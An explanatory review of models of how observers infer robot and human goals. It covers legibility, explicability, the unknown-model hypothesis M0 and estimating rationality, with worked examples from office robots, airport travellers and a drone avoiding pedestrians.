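If people reasoned as the formula assumes, greater exaggeration would always make the goal clearer. Dragan and Srinivasa suspected that too much exaggeration would confuse people, so they set an upper limit on C and had their program find the most legible path within it. They call the set of paths below the limit a trust region, because they trust their model of the observer only there. Their symbol for the limit is β, which is unrelated to the rationality parameter.

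To test this, they created a direct path for a moving dot and six legible paths with cost limits of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. They recruited 320 people online, and 297 of them gave usable answers. Each person watched a slow, 28-second video of one path and stopped it when they felt confident about which of two goals the dot was heading for.

All paths with limits of 20 or more were significantly more legible than the direct path. The average score was highest at a limit of 40. Dragan and Srinivasa had expected the score to fall significantly after some point, but it didn't, even at 320. However, individual answers for the highest limits showed that people had either guessed near the beginning or waited until the end, so the scores didn't show what people thought in the middle of the movement.

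In a follow-up study, they showed 90 people the first half of the direct path, the path with a limit of 40 or the path with a limit of 320. Participants predicted the goal, rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and rated how strongly they believed the robot was going for neither goal. The researchers counted confidence in a wrong prediction as negative. Confidence was highest for the path with a limit of 40, and they report that it was significantly lower at 320. (They print a p-value of 0.45 for this comparison, which doesn't fit the test statistic and is probably another misprint.) The result for "neither goal" was much clearer, with participants believing this significantly more at 320 than at 40 (p < 0.001).

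Even so, the success rates in the researchers' chart are all above 80 per cent. Most people who saw the most exaggerated path seem to have picked the right goal when they had to choose, although they were more inclined to think the robot was going for neither. The forced choice resembled a closed hypothesis set, because people could only say which of the two goals fitted better. The "neither goal" question let them express doubts about both.

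So observers began to doubt the model's assumptions at a level of exaggeration where the formula predicts they would become more certain. The follow-up compared only three paths, so it can't show exactly where between 40 and 320 this happened. Asking about "neither goal" may also have encouraged people to consider a possibility they would otherwise have ignored.

The study also does not show which belief the participants had given up. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that observers may think the robot is malfunctioning or doing something else entirely. A malfunctioning robot would not be rational, but a robot heading efficiently for an object outside the picture would be. Observers might also consider the robot rational if they saw the exaggeration as an attempt to communicate. The participants had clearly begun to doubt that the robot was heading for one of the two goals in the usual way, but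 they may not have doubted that it was rational.

### Whether the trust region explains the confusion

The trust region prevents the robot from choosing a very strange path, but it doesn't change how the formula calculates the observer's beliefs. If a robot with a faulty joint took such a path by accident, the formula would still predict that the observer was almost certain of the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that the trust region does not "fix the model itself".

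In her thesis, Dragan partly explains why limiting the path's cost helps. She suggests that the observer may consider a "something else" hypothesis alongside the listed goals. The higher the path's cost, the worse the listed goals explain it, and the more probable "something else" becomes. Limiting the cost of the whole path also limits the cost of every part of it. For a given prior probability of "something else", this limits how probable the observer can come to think it is.

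When there are three objects and the goal is the middle one, the most legible path is the direct one, because exaggerating in either direction would suggest one of the outer objects. With only a cup and a bottle, the hand can swing far to the right without suggesting another goal, because the observer's list of possible goals includes nothing there. If she suspected that there was something further to the right, the swing would make her less sure that the goal was the bottle.

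This account explains why people might become confused, but it doesn't predict when. Dragan writes that the trust region only approximates Bayesian inference about "something else", and that even an exact calculation would depend on a parameter that researchers would have to tune or learn. In the experiment, the best limit came from the participants' answers. That limit applies only to that scene, because it covers the path's total cost, not just its extra cost. A limit that allows a wide swing towards a nearby object might rule out even a direct reach for a distant one.

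The right limit probably depends on the agent as well. In the first experiment, exaggeration helped least when the character was a person. Viewers usually identified the goal correctly but took longer to answer. Dragan and Srinivasa think people lose confidence when a human moves even slightly unpredictably, and that legible human motion would need a tighter limit. According to the thesis, observers' expectations also change as they get used to a robot, which alters the cost function.

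## An office robot and the hypothesis that all the observer's models are wrong

Dragan suggested that observers might keep a "something else" hypothesis, but her trust region only approximated it. Sreedharan and colleagues include such a hypothesis in the observer model and redefine explicability, legibility and predictability around it. Their observer can lose confidence in every goal on her list at once. This doesn't change the goals' relative odds, so behaviour that makes no sense to her can still strongly favour one of them over the others.

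The example is a robot that runs errands in an office, such as delivering things to employees and emptying bins. It moves down, left or right on a grid and can never return to a square. A floor manager watches it to make sure it is working properly. From experience, she thinks it is delivering either coffee or mail, though she knows it may have a goal she has not considered. The robot is in fact delivering coffee.

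Each possibility the manager considers is an explicit model of the robot's goal, actions, costs and starting situation. Combined with a rationality model, usually noisy rationality, it gives a likelihood for anything the robot might do.

Sreedharan and colleagues then add the unknown-model hypothesis, M0, that none of the explicit models is right. M0 gives the same small probability to every possible behaviour, including those the explicit models favour. They assume the observer starts with less confidence in M0 than in any explicit model. Statisticians have used the same device to allow for kinds of event nobody has seen before.

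An agent that acted at random would fit M0 perfectly, and Sreedharan and colleagues note that the noisy-rationality model reduces to M0 when β is 0. The two are identical only if they cover the same set of behaviours. Under noisy rationality with β at 0, a coffee robot still delivers the coffee, while M0 also includes routes that deliver nothing.

### Three measures from one set of beliefs

As the robot moves, the manager uses Bayes' rule to update her confidence in each model, including M0. The updated probability is called the posterior. Sreedharan and colleagues define all three measures in terms of her updated beliefs:

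- Explicability is the combined posterior of all the explicit models, which equals 1 − P(M0 | prefix).
- Legibility is the combined posterior of the explicit models in which the robot has its actual goal.
- Predictability is the probability that she gives to the robot's actual completion, averaged over all her models, including M0.

Legibility can also concern other features of the robot, such as its abilities. The formula for predictability weights each model by P(M), the symbol for a prior. For the formula to follow from the rules of probability, P(M) has to mean the manager's current confidence in the model.

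Four routes through the office illustrate the differences.

| Route | How it relates to the two goals | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | A good start towards either | Explicable but not legible |
| P2 | A good start towards delivering coffee only | Explicable and legible |
| P3 | Equally bad for both, but with one likely way to continue | Predictable |
| P4 | Rules out mail by going a very long way round | Not legible, though older measures would favour it |

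The older definitions return when the observer's beliefs are restricted in particular ways. For explicability, she has one explicit model, M, and judges only the complete plan. Her confidence in M is then:

P(M | plan) = P(plan | M) × P(M) / [P(plan | M) × P(M) + c]

Here c is the contribution of M0, which is the same for every plan. The more probable a plan is under M, the more explicable it is. If all optimal plans are equally likely and the rest have zero likelihood, a plan is either explicable or not, as in the survey by Chakraborti and colleagues. Under noisy rationality, explicability falls as the plan's extra cost rises.

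Legibility in the older sense requires that M0 have a prior of zero, that the explicit models differ only in their goals, and that one of them be correct. The score is then the probability of the true goal, as it was for the robot arm, with more weight on early moments. Predictability also requires a prior of zero on M0, and a single explicit model that matches the robot. If only the prediction made after t actions counts, the result is the t-predictability of Fisac and colleagues.

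These restrictions explain why explicability and legibility had looked like separate topics. An observer with only one explicit model had no goal to infer, and an observer with a zero prior on M0 could never come to suspect that all her models were wrong, whatever the agent did.

### Coffee, mail or neither

The office robot in the previous section took a detour that was 14 units worse than the best route if it was fetching coffee and 20 units worse if it was fetching the mail. With those two goals and a β of 1, the observer was 99.8% sure of coffee. Now suppose that she gives M0 a prior of 0.01 and each goal a prior of 0.495. (Sreedharan and colleagues print priors of 0.445, 0.445 and 0.01 in the appendix to their 2020 preprint. These add up to only 0.9, so 0.445 is probably a misprint.)

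Suppose also that the robot could take 1,000 different paths. M0 gives each of them a probability of 1 in 1,000. If nearly all of the paths are much worse than the best one for either goal, the normalising constants for coffee and mail are both close to 1. The prior times the likelihood is then:

- coffee: 0.495 × e⁻¹⁴ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁷
- mail: 0.495 × e⁻²⁰ ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁹
- M0: 0.01 × 1/1,000 = 1.0 × 10⁻⁵

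Rescaled to add up to 1, these give M0 about 96%, coffee about 4% and mail about 0.01%. The odds of coffee against mail are still 403 to 1, because M0 adds the same amount to the total whether she is considering coffee or mail.

The next table shows what happens as the detour gets worse, with mail always 6 units worse than coffee.

| Extra cost if coffee | Probability of coffee | Probability of M0 | Probability of coffee if M0 is false |
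|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 0.002% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 69% | 31% | 99.8% |
| 14 | 4% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 99.99% | 99.8% |

The closed hypothesis set gave only the last column. With M0, the observer has two separate judgements, and her overall confidence in coffee is their product:

P(coffee | detour) = P(not M0 | detour) × P(coffee | detour, not M0) ≈ 0.04 × 0.998

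The first factor is the detour's explicability. The second is its legibility if one of the explicit models is right. The detour is therefore illegible overall but highly legible if one of those models is right. This describes at least part of the case that puzzled Chakraborti and colleagues, in which behaviour makes no sense but still reveals the goal. The observer has almost abandoned her models of the robot, but she can still say that if it is doing one of the two jobs, it is fetching coffee.

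Someone choosing whether to clear a path to the coffee machine or the mail room needs only the second factor, but should look at the first when deciding whether to switch the robot off.

Adding M0 also limits how much exaggeration helps. In this example, M0 becomes more probable than coffee when the extra cost exceeds

(1/β) × ln(prior of coffee / prior of M0 × number of possible paths)

which is ln(49.5 × 1,000), or about 10.8 units. Unlike the trust region, this limit applies to extra cost, so it would not rule out a direct reach for a distant object.

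However, it depends on two numbers that are hard to estimate. If the prior of M0 were 0.001, the same detour would leave coffee at 29% and M0 at 71%. The number of possible paths matters just as much and grows quickly with the length of the journey. Ten more junctions with two exits each would turn 1,000 paths into about a million. If the normalising constants stayed close to 1, each path would be so improbable under M0 that coffee would get 97% and M0 only 2%. An observer can't easily count the things a robot might have done, and her doubts about the robot seem unlikely to depend so heavily on that number.

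### Why inexplicable plans come out as illegible

Sreedharan and colleagues say that in their framework, "inexplicable plans are also illegible". They argue that people are rarely certain about an agent and seldom rule out that something has gone wrong with it. An observer who sees a wildly inefficient route should question her beliefs instead of becoming sure of the goal.

Legibility can never be higher than explicability, because explicability is defined as the combined posterior of all the explicit models, while legibility counts only the ones with the right goal. This holds whatever the likelihoods are and however rational the agent is. Once the detour's explicability has dropped to 4%, its legibility can't be more than 4%.

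This depends on leaving M0 out of the legibility score, which Sreedharan and colleagues do because M0 is not an explicit model in the observer's mind. But M0 means only that no explicit model is right, and a model includes much more than a goal. If the corridor is blocked or the robot's map is wrong, the explicit coffee model is false even though the robot is fetching coffee. Sreedharan and colleagues themselves say that explicable planning matters mainly when the agent's real model may not be among those the observer has in mind.

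Suppose the manager thinks that, if she is wrong about the robot, there is a 50% chance that it is fetching coffee for reasons she hasn't understood. After the detour, her confidence that it is fetching coffee would then be 4% plus half of 96%, or 52%. The framework sets that 50% chance to zero, so it rules out by definition the case where the robot is fetching coffee for reasons she hasn't understood. Yet an observer could reasonably doubt her model of the robot's map or abilities without doubting her idea of its goal. The nurse who watched the delivery robot turn into the service passage was in roughly this position.

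Settling on M0 doesn't help the observer decide which new goal to consider either. A manager who has done so has no more reason to suspect a third delivery than a broken wheel. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that it may be necessary to identify the new hypothesis explicitly, especially if she will see the robot again. Surprised people often want someone to supply that hypothesis. In a survey reported in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), participants rated their surprise at a robot's behaviour from 1 to 5 and said whether they would like an explanation. Each additional point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6).

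M0 also cannot help the observer predict what comes next. Sreedharan and colleagues expect it to have less influence on predictability, because it treats all completions alike. M0 does leave the order of the completions unchanged, but it changes their probabilities. Suppose that ten completions are possible after the detour and only one makes sense for a robot fetching coffee. An observer who ignored M0 would be almost certain of that completion. With M0 at 96%, she would give it about 14% and each of the others about 10%. If only one completion remained, it would still be certain, as it was for the grid robot.

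In the third of three user studies, Sreedharan and colleagues tested whether people find inexplicable plans illegible. Of the 31 people who judged an expected path, 28 named the right goal from the two offered. Of the 30 who judged an odd path, 27 said the robot was pursuing neither goal.

The difference is far too large to be due to chance. But the researchers had told participants that the robot might have other tasks, which invited them to consider something like M0. The result shows that people use an open hypothesis set when given one, but not how often they would think of it themselves. The study also didn't record which of the two goals the 27 would have picked if forced to choose. Dragan and Srinivasa did ask for both judgements about their most exaggerated path, and the answers fit the two factors in the coffee example.

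The gap between the two factors also matters for an agent that wants to hide its goal. Sreedharan and colleagues list inexplicable plans, which raise the probability of M0, among the ways to confuse an observer. The coffee detour would confuse the manager in this way, but if she later learned that the robot had been doing one of the two jobs after all, she would know which one. To keep its goal secret even then, the robot would need a route that was about equally bad for both jobs.

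Later researchers have kept M0 for explicability and mostly left it out of legibility. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, add a "virtual" target that stands for random behaviour, and an explicable agent tries to make this target improbable. Their legible agent tries to make the observer as certain as possible of its real goal, and the virtual target is not among the possibilities. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* also uses a closed set of goals. Its tests showed that the planner needed an extra term to balance legibility against efficiency, and this term, like the trust region, restrains only the robot.

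### Whether surprise depends on the alternatives

The framework has two further properties concerning how surprised an observer should be. First, a plan's explicability depends on what else the agent could have done, whereas in earlier definitions it depended only on the plan's distance from the nearest expected plan.

Suppose a robot has one known job, and M0 again has a prior of 0.01 and covers 1,000 paths. The robot takes a path 10 units worse than the best one. If all the other paths are even worse, the path's explicability is 82%. If five of those other paths are instead only 1 unit worse than the best, its explicability falls to 61%, because the robot has passed up six good options instead of one.

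Sreedharan and colleagues also require that the new alternatives not make the optimal plan less probable. Noisy rationality violates this condition. In this example, the new alternatives lower the probability of the best path from nearly 100% to 35%. That is still hundreds of times its probability under M0, so the path remains almost perfectly explicable. The condition would matter more in an office where hundreds of paths were about equally good, because each would be hardly more probable under the explicit model than under M0.

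Sreedharan and colleagues tested this property with 22 people. The average surprise was 8.227 when there were more good alternatives and 7.591 when there were fewer, with a p-value of 0.0401. The difference is in the direction they predicted, but the evidence is weak because the study was small and the result would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing three predictions.

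The second property is that behaviour is equally explicable whether one explicit model accounts for it or several do. The manager should be no more surprised by route P1, which suits both jobs, than by P2, which suits only delivering coffee. This seems sensible, because someone can find a robot's behaviour normal without knowing which of its usual jobs it is doing.

In the study of this property, average surprise was 2.218 in a group of 32 people and 1.867 in a group of 31, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.4). This means the data are compatible with the two groups being equal, but it doesn't show that they are. With about 30 people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of around 0.7 standard deviations, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. To support the property, the researchers would have had to decide in advance how large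 a difference would matter, then show that the real one was smaller.

The three user studies appear only in the 2020 preprint. In the version published a year later, Sreedharan and colleagues call them "preliminary" and write that the new properties need further validation in more general settings.

### The second time it happens

Sreedharan and colleagues designed the framework for single encounters. For an observer who sees the same robot every day, they suggest carrying her posterior over from one encounter to the next when calculating legibility and predictability, but they write that explicability needs more care.

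In the coffee example, the manager gives M0 a probability of 96% after one detour. If she starts the next day with that belief and the robot takes the same detour, the probability of M0 rises to 99.997% and the explicability of the detour falls from 4% to 0.003%. Each repetition makes her more certain that she doesn't understand the robot. A real floor manager would expect the detour by the end of the week, but this one never does, because its probability under M0 stays at 1 in 1,000 however many times she sees it.

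Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020) assume in *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* that surprise fades. They consider a robot waiter that carries food from a kitchen to two booths. It can't pass between the tables, but the customers don't know this and expect it to take the short cut. The restaurant could put up barriers that make the obstruction obvious, so that customers would expect the robot's roundabout route. It would pay for the barriers once, while an inexplicable route may bother customers every time they see it.

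To compare the two, Kulkarni and colleagues give each repetition less weight than the one before. If the first inexplicable trip has a penalty of I, the total over T trips is:

I + γI + γ²I + … + γᵀ⁻¹I = I × (1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number below 1, and 1 − γ represents the chance that the observer will ignore the oddity. With γ set to 0.9, ten trips count as about 6.5 surprising ones, and no number of trips can count as more than 10. In the program's calculation with this value, the barriers were worth adding for customers the robot might serve up to ten times, but not for customers who would see it only once.

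The discount can also favour making no changes. In a delivery-truck problem, the changes that made the robot's behaviour explicable also gave it more work on every trip. Kulkarni and colleagues didn't discount the extra work, so over 50 repetitions it outweighed people's fading surprise, and the program recommended no changes.

The value of 0.9 didn't come from observing people, and the formula doesn't explain why surprise should fade. The customers may have learned that the robot always goes round the tables, or they may have stopped paying attention. Customers who had learned its habits could infer which booth it was heading for as soon as it set off, while those who ignored it would infer nothing. Only the first group would have a reason to be surprised if the robot one day went straight between the tables.

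Sreedharan and colleagues favour learning as at least part of the explanation. They suggest that the observer forms a new hypothesis to account for the first oddity, then uses it to interpret what the agent does later. Suppose that after the first detour the manager gives a 10% probability to the idea that the robot is fetching coffee but can't use the main corridor. If such a robot would take the detour nine times out of ten, a second detour raises that probability to 99%. The robot's behaviour is now explicable and its goal is legible. This depends on her having thought of the corridor, and the framework has no mechanism for coming up with new hypotheses.

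In their later book, Sreedharan and colleagues repeat the assumption that surprise fades. Some evidence suggests that people do get used to robots. Participants in *Participant Perceptions of a Robotic Coach Conducting Positive Psychology Exercises* (2022) said the coach surprised them at first, but they got used to it over several sessions. One felt better prepared in later sessions but also reflected less, because the interactions had become predictable. However, these people were surprised by the robot itself, not by anything odd it did.

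*User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots* (2023) describes an experiment that comes closer to the manager's situation. People worked with a robot through four rounds in which it failed repeatedly. The robot explained its failures to some people in the same detail every time, while for others the explanations became shorter with each round or dropped to a lower level of detail after the first. The researchers wanted to know whether a robot could explain less once people had seen the same failure before. A robot that keeps failing still differs from one that succeeds by a strange route, because each failure gives people a practical reason to keep noticing it.

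## Erratic travellers and pedestrians: estimating how rational an agent is

The manager who falls back on M0 no longer trusts any of her models of the robot. A milder response is to keep assuming noisy rationality but treat the rationality parameter β as unknown. The observer then estimates β from the same behaviour she uses to infer the goal. When the agent wastes effort, her estimate falls, and she becomes less sure where it is going and what it will do next. If the estimate reaches 0, she is left with something close to M0.

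### How wandering misleads the standard formulas

Suppose airport security staff want to know which gate a passenger is heading for. She crosses the terminal several times to buy a newspaper, use the bathroom and get coffee. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, showed that staff who use the cost-based approach don't need to follow her around, because its ranking of the gates depends only on where she came in and where she is now. Staff can also calculate in advance how close to a gate she must be before it becomes the most likely one.

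In a second paper, *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, Masters and Sardina (2019) found that wandering can make an observer more confident about a passenger's goal. The ranking of goals may still be right, but the observer should be less confident about a passenger who has wandered for an hour than about one who has walked straight towards a gate.

In one example, a traveller on a grid has three possible goals. He sets off along a shortest route to goal 1, then walks in circles, returning each time to the same square. Every lap wastes the same effort whatever his goal is, so it provides no new evidence about where he is going. But with β set to 0.1, Ramírez and Geffner's formula gives goal 1 a probability of 42% when he first reaches the square, 47% on his second visit and 48% on his tenth.

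The cause is the way the formula turns costs into likelihoods. Its odds of exp(−βΔ) to 1, where Δ is the added cost of including the observed actions, correspond to a likelihood of

1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

When Δ is 0, this is a half, because the agent had an equally good plan without those actions. When Δ is large, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters. At first, the 1 lowers the probability of goal 1, which has the smallest Δ, more than it lowers the probabilities of the other goals. Each lap increases Δ for all three goals, so this effect gradually disappears and goal 1 becomes more probable relative to the others. Masters and Sardina proved that the same happens whenever a route becomes worse by an equal amount for every goal.

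They found a different fault in a formula by Mor Vered and colleagues, which scores a goal by dividing the cost of the best plan by the cost of the best plan that includes the observed actions. A traveller who walks two loops and returns to his starting point gives no clue to his destination. Yet the formula raises the probability of the furthest goal from 33% to 37%, because the same amount of wasted effort lowers the ratio less for a long journey than for a short one. If he wanders for long enough, the furthest goal always becomes the most probable.

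### Measuring rationality without knowing the goal

An observer who doesn't know the goal can't simply check whether the agent is pursuing it efficiently. Masters and Sardina illustrate this with a cook who may be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes is a waste of time if he wants eggs, but this doesn't make him irrational, because he may want potatoes. Heating the oven is different, because it doesn't help with any of the three dishes. They therefore judge an agent by whichever goal makes its behaviour look best:

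rationality measure = the highest value, over all goals, of (cost of the best plan) / (cost of the best plan that includes the observed actions)

The measure is 1 if the behaviour is optimal for at least one goal, and it falls towards 0 as the behaviour becomes more wasteful for all of them. Masters and Sardina use it to set β:

β = (rationality measure)^γ

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−β × extra cost)

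The constant γ (gamma, unrelated to the earlier discount factor) determines how quickly confidence falls as the agent becomes more wasteful. The formula is called self-modulating because the agent's behaviour adjusts β automatically. It also omits the 1 in the denominator, so walking in circles no longer makes goal 1 more likely. With γ set to 2, the probability of goal 1 falls from 98% on the first visit to 58% on the second and 34% on the tenth.

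In another of their examples, the traveller starts towards goal 1 but then zigzags across the map. The table covers five points on his route. The extra costs are calculated from the probabilities Masters and Sardina report.

| Point | Extra cost for goals 1, 2 and 3 | Likeliest goal with β fixed at 1 | Rationality measure | Self-adjusted β | Likeliest goal with self-adjusted β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
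| v | 0, 4.1, 8.8 | Goal 1, 97% | 1 | 1 | Goal 1, 98% |
| w | 17.1, 14.1, 10.0 | Goal 3, 98% | 0.48 | 0.23 | Goal 3, 63% |
| x | 17.1, 16.5, 18.8 | Goal 2, 61% | 0.41 | 0.17 | Goal 2, 39% |
| y | 18.8, 24.1, 28.8 | Goal 1, 99.5% | 0.39 | 0.15 | Goal 1, 60% |
| z | 33.1, 30.1, 29.7 | Goal 3, 61% | 0.27 | 0.07 | Goal 3, 36% |

At y, for example, the shortest route to goal 1 has length 12.1, and the shortest one that includes the traveller's path so far has length 30.9, a ratio of 0.39. The ratios for the other goals are lower (0.29 and 0.24), so the rationality measure is 0.39 and β is 0.39², or about 0.15. The three goals then get scores of exp(−0.15 × 18.8), exp(−0.15 × 24.1) and exp(−0.15 × 28.8), which rescale to about 60%, 27% and 13%.

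Both methods always rank the goals in the same order. But an observer who kept β at 1 would be almost certain of goal 3 at w and of goal 1 at y. An observer who adjusts β changes her mind just as often, but after v she is never that certain.

One of the paper's theorems states that whenever a route becomes worse for every goal, the probabilities of any two goals move closer together. The zigzag route is a counterexample. Between x and y the extra cost rises for all three goals, yet the gap between goals 1 and 2 widens from 4 percentage points to 33. The proof covers the fall in β, but not the possible growth in the differences between the extra costs. The formula's answer is still sensible here, since the traveller has moved almost directly towards goal 1 after x. The theorem also fails for the traveller walking in circles. Between his first and second visits to the square, the gap between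 goals 2 and 3 widens from about 2 percentage points to 16, because goal 2 gains more of the probability that goal 1 loses. When the waste is the same for every goal, the odds between any two goals move closer to even, but the gap between their probabilities can still widen.

Masters and Sardina support the formula with proofs and routes like these, not with data on real travellers. The examples show that confidence falls when it should, but not whether it falls by the right amount. Testing whether 60% is right at y would require observing many erratic travellers and checking where they ended up. No such data support setting γ to 2 either.

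The result also depends on the unit of cost. For the hospital robot in the service passage, the rationality measure is 20/24, which gives a β of 0.69. With that β, the nurse is 98.5% sure that the robot is going to the pharmacy. If she had measured the distances in tens of metres, β would be the same but the extra costs would be ten times smaller, and she would be only 60% sure.

Another difficulty is that the rationality measure can never rise, because each new observation either increases the cost of the best remaining plan or leaves it unchanged. A traveller who zigzags for a while and then walks straight to goal 1 will be treated as erratic for the rest of his journey. Masters and Sardina leave restoring confidence in such an agent to future work.

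### A drone that watches a pedestrian

A robot moving among people can collide with them if its predictions are overconfident. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied a small drone that has to cross a room while a person walks through it. The drone's model assumes the person is noisily rational.

They call β "model confidence" rather than treating it as a measure of how rational she really is. If she steps around a coffee spill that the drone can't detect, she is behaving sensibly, but the model will predict her movements badly. A low β means only that the model doesn't explain what she is doing.

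The drone keeps a probability for each of about ten possible values of β. After every step the person takes, it updates them using Bayes' rule:

new P(β) ∝ P(step | position, goal, β) × old P(β)

To predict where the pedestrian will be, the drone makes a separate forecast for each value of β and averages the forecasts, weighting each by the probability of its β. If low values of β become more likely, the combined forecast spreads out and the drone has to keep clear of a larger area.

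In a simplified example, β is either 3 or 0, and the two values are equally likely at first. The person's goal is far away, and at each step she moves one metre forwards, backwards, left or right. A sideways step makes her route about 1 metre longer, and a backward step makes it 2 metres longer. If β is 3, she steps forwards 91% of the time and to a given side 4.5% of the time. If β is 0, she steps in each direction 25% of the time.

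| What the person has done | Probability that β is 3 | Probability that her next step is forwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 58% |
| Three steps forwards | 98% | 89% |
| Then one step to the side | 90% | 84% |
| Then a second | 61% | 65% |
| Then a third | 22% | 39% |

This update can be too slow. If the person had first taken ten steps forwards instead of three, she would have to take eight sideways steps before 0 became the more likely value, and in that time she could walk into the drone. Fisac and colleagues therefore let the probabilities drift back towards equality between steps, so that old observations gradually lose their influence. The drift also allows confidence to recover, which the rationality measure does not allow.

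To test the method, they recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings. They then replayed the walks while a simulated drone flew through the same space, and compared the adaptive drone with two that kept β fixed, one at 0.05 and one at 10. In the first setting, people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, and all three drones performed about equally well. In the second, people had to avoid a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's model. The adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance, while the other two came closer to the person. It also reached its destination sooner.

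In the third setting, people walked to two known goals and then back to where they had started, which was not on the drone's list. Here the drone had to estimate the goal and β together. It gave a probability to every combination of the two and updated each combination in the same way:

new P(β, goal) ∝ P(step | position, goal, β) × old P(β, goal)

On the way back to the start, the person's movement matched neither known goal, so low values of β became more probable. All three drones kept about the same distance from her, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

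These results support estimating β over fixing it at an extreme value. They don't show that estimating β beats a well-chosen intermediate value, because Fisac and colleagues didn't test one. The test also used recordings of people, who couldn't react to the drone. The method assumes that people won't react, although pedestrians often step aside for a robot or stop to look at it.

The same approach works with models that don't assume rationality. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) describes a self-driving car that uses a predictor called Trajectron++. In one case, it approaches a junction at 21 metres per second with the right of way, while another car sets off early from a stop line. Trajectron++ predicts that the other car will stay still because the cars around it do. Once the other car moves, the self-driving car lowers its confidence estimate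 for the prediction and detects a possible collision 47.8 metres before the junction's stop line. Without a confidence estimate, it detects the danger at 5.83 metres, about 0.3 seconds away at that speed, and crashes despite braking as hard as it can.

Later researchers have estimated the goal and β together for several people at once. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) simulate thousands of possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor, which lets them update the forecast for one person about 125 times a second. They tested the method on a wheeled robot that patrolled a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room while up to five people walked around in it.

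### Doubt about rationality becomes doubt about the goal

Take the office robot's detour again, with an extra cost of 14 units for coffee and 20 for mail. With equal priors and equal normalising constants:

P(coffee | detour) = 1 / (1 + exp(−6β))

This gives 99.8% when β is 1, about 65% when β is 0.1 and 50% when β is 0. An observer who concludes that the robot is nearly random can therefore tell little about where it is going.

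With β fixed at 1, she would have been 99.8% sure of coffee no matter how absurd the route was. Masters and Sardina's formula corrects this. Suppose the best route takes 20 units for either errand and γ is 2.

| Extra cost if coffee | Extra cost if mail | Self-adjusted β | Probability of coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | 99.8% |
| 14 | 20 | 0.35 | 89% |
| 100 | 106 | 0.03 | 54% |

The manager who used M0 could still say that if the robot was doing one of its two known jobs, it was almost certainly fetching coffee. An observer who has lowered β from 1 to 0.1 will be only 65% sure which job the robot is doing, even if someone assures her that it is one of the two.

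A joint estimate of β and the goal preserves more information because it includes a separate estimate of the goal for each value of β. The observer can still conclude that the robot is fetching coffee if it is careful. But she has nearly ruled out that it is careful, so this conclusion has little effect on her overall confidence that it is fetching coffee.

Whether she is right to be less sure depends on why the robot took the detour. If it often picks routes carelessly, a difference of 6 units is weak evidence of its destination, and 65% may be about right. But if a blocked corridor forced it to waste 14 units whichever errand it was on, only the remaining 6 units reflect its own choice. If it was fetching the mail, it would have wasted those 6 for no reason, so the higher figure would be closer to the truth.

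### What one number cannot represent

The coffee spill shows the main weakness of this approach. Everyone walked around the spill, but a drone that responds by lowering β can't learn that people avoid that spot. It just predicts that they could go almost anywhere. If someone added the spill to its model, the drone could predict which way people will go. Otherwise it will fail to predict the next person's detour too.

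Sometimes a habit has no effect on β. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of a person who leaves home for either a grocery shop to the northeast or a workplace to the southeast. Two routes to the shop are equally fast, but she always takes the one that starts by going north, because it passes through a park. One day she walks east. Someone who knew her habits would infer that she was going to work, but an observer who considers only travel time can't tell. Starting east adds no time to either journey, so the two goals remain equally likely whatever the value of β.

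Elhadad and colleagues instead learn how an agent behaves for each goal from examples of past behaviour. In one test, they made a simulated agent turn round on the spot before every action. After seeing 30% of a route, with six goals to choose from, their simplest method scored 0.84 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy. A method that had learned only efficient behaviour scored 0.57. But their approach needs examples for every goal and can choose only from a fixed list of goals.

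An agent that changes goals can also look random. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (Yin, Lu and Mou, 2025) reports 500 simulations of a target that switched goals every 30 to 100 steps. It compares four observers that differed in whether they estimated a parameter equivalent to β and whether they allowed for changes of goal.

| Observer | Average probability given to the true goal | Accuracy in predicting position |
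|---|---|---|
| Fixed β, fixed goal | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Estimated β, fixed goal | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Fixed β, changing goal | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Estimated β, changing goal | 0.34 | 0.61 |

Estimating β did not help an observer who assumed that the goal never changed. She had to treat every change of direction as noise, so her estimate of β was wrong too. Allowing for changes of goal helped, and estimating β as well then helped further, though by less. But the simulated target moved exactly as noisy rationality predicts, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would handle other kinds of error.

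The hardest case is a goal that isn't on the list. The cook who heats the oven looks irrational to an observer who is considering only eggs, potatoes and soup, but he may be baking a cake. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, tackle this problem for a robot arm that helps a person steer it towards an object. They calculate a separate β for each goal:

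estimated β = (number of time steps × number of dimensions of movement) / (2 × extra cost)

A goal gets a high value if the person has wasted little effort relative to the time that has passed. Unlike probabilities, these values don't have to add up to 1, so they can all be low at once.

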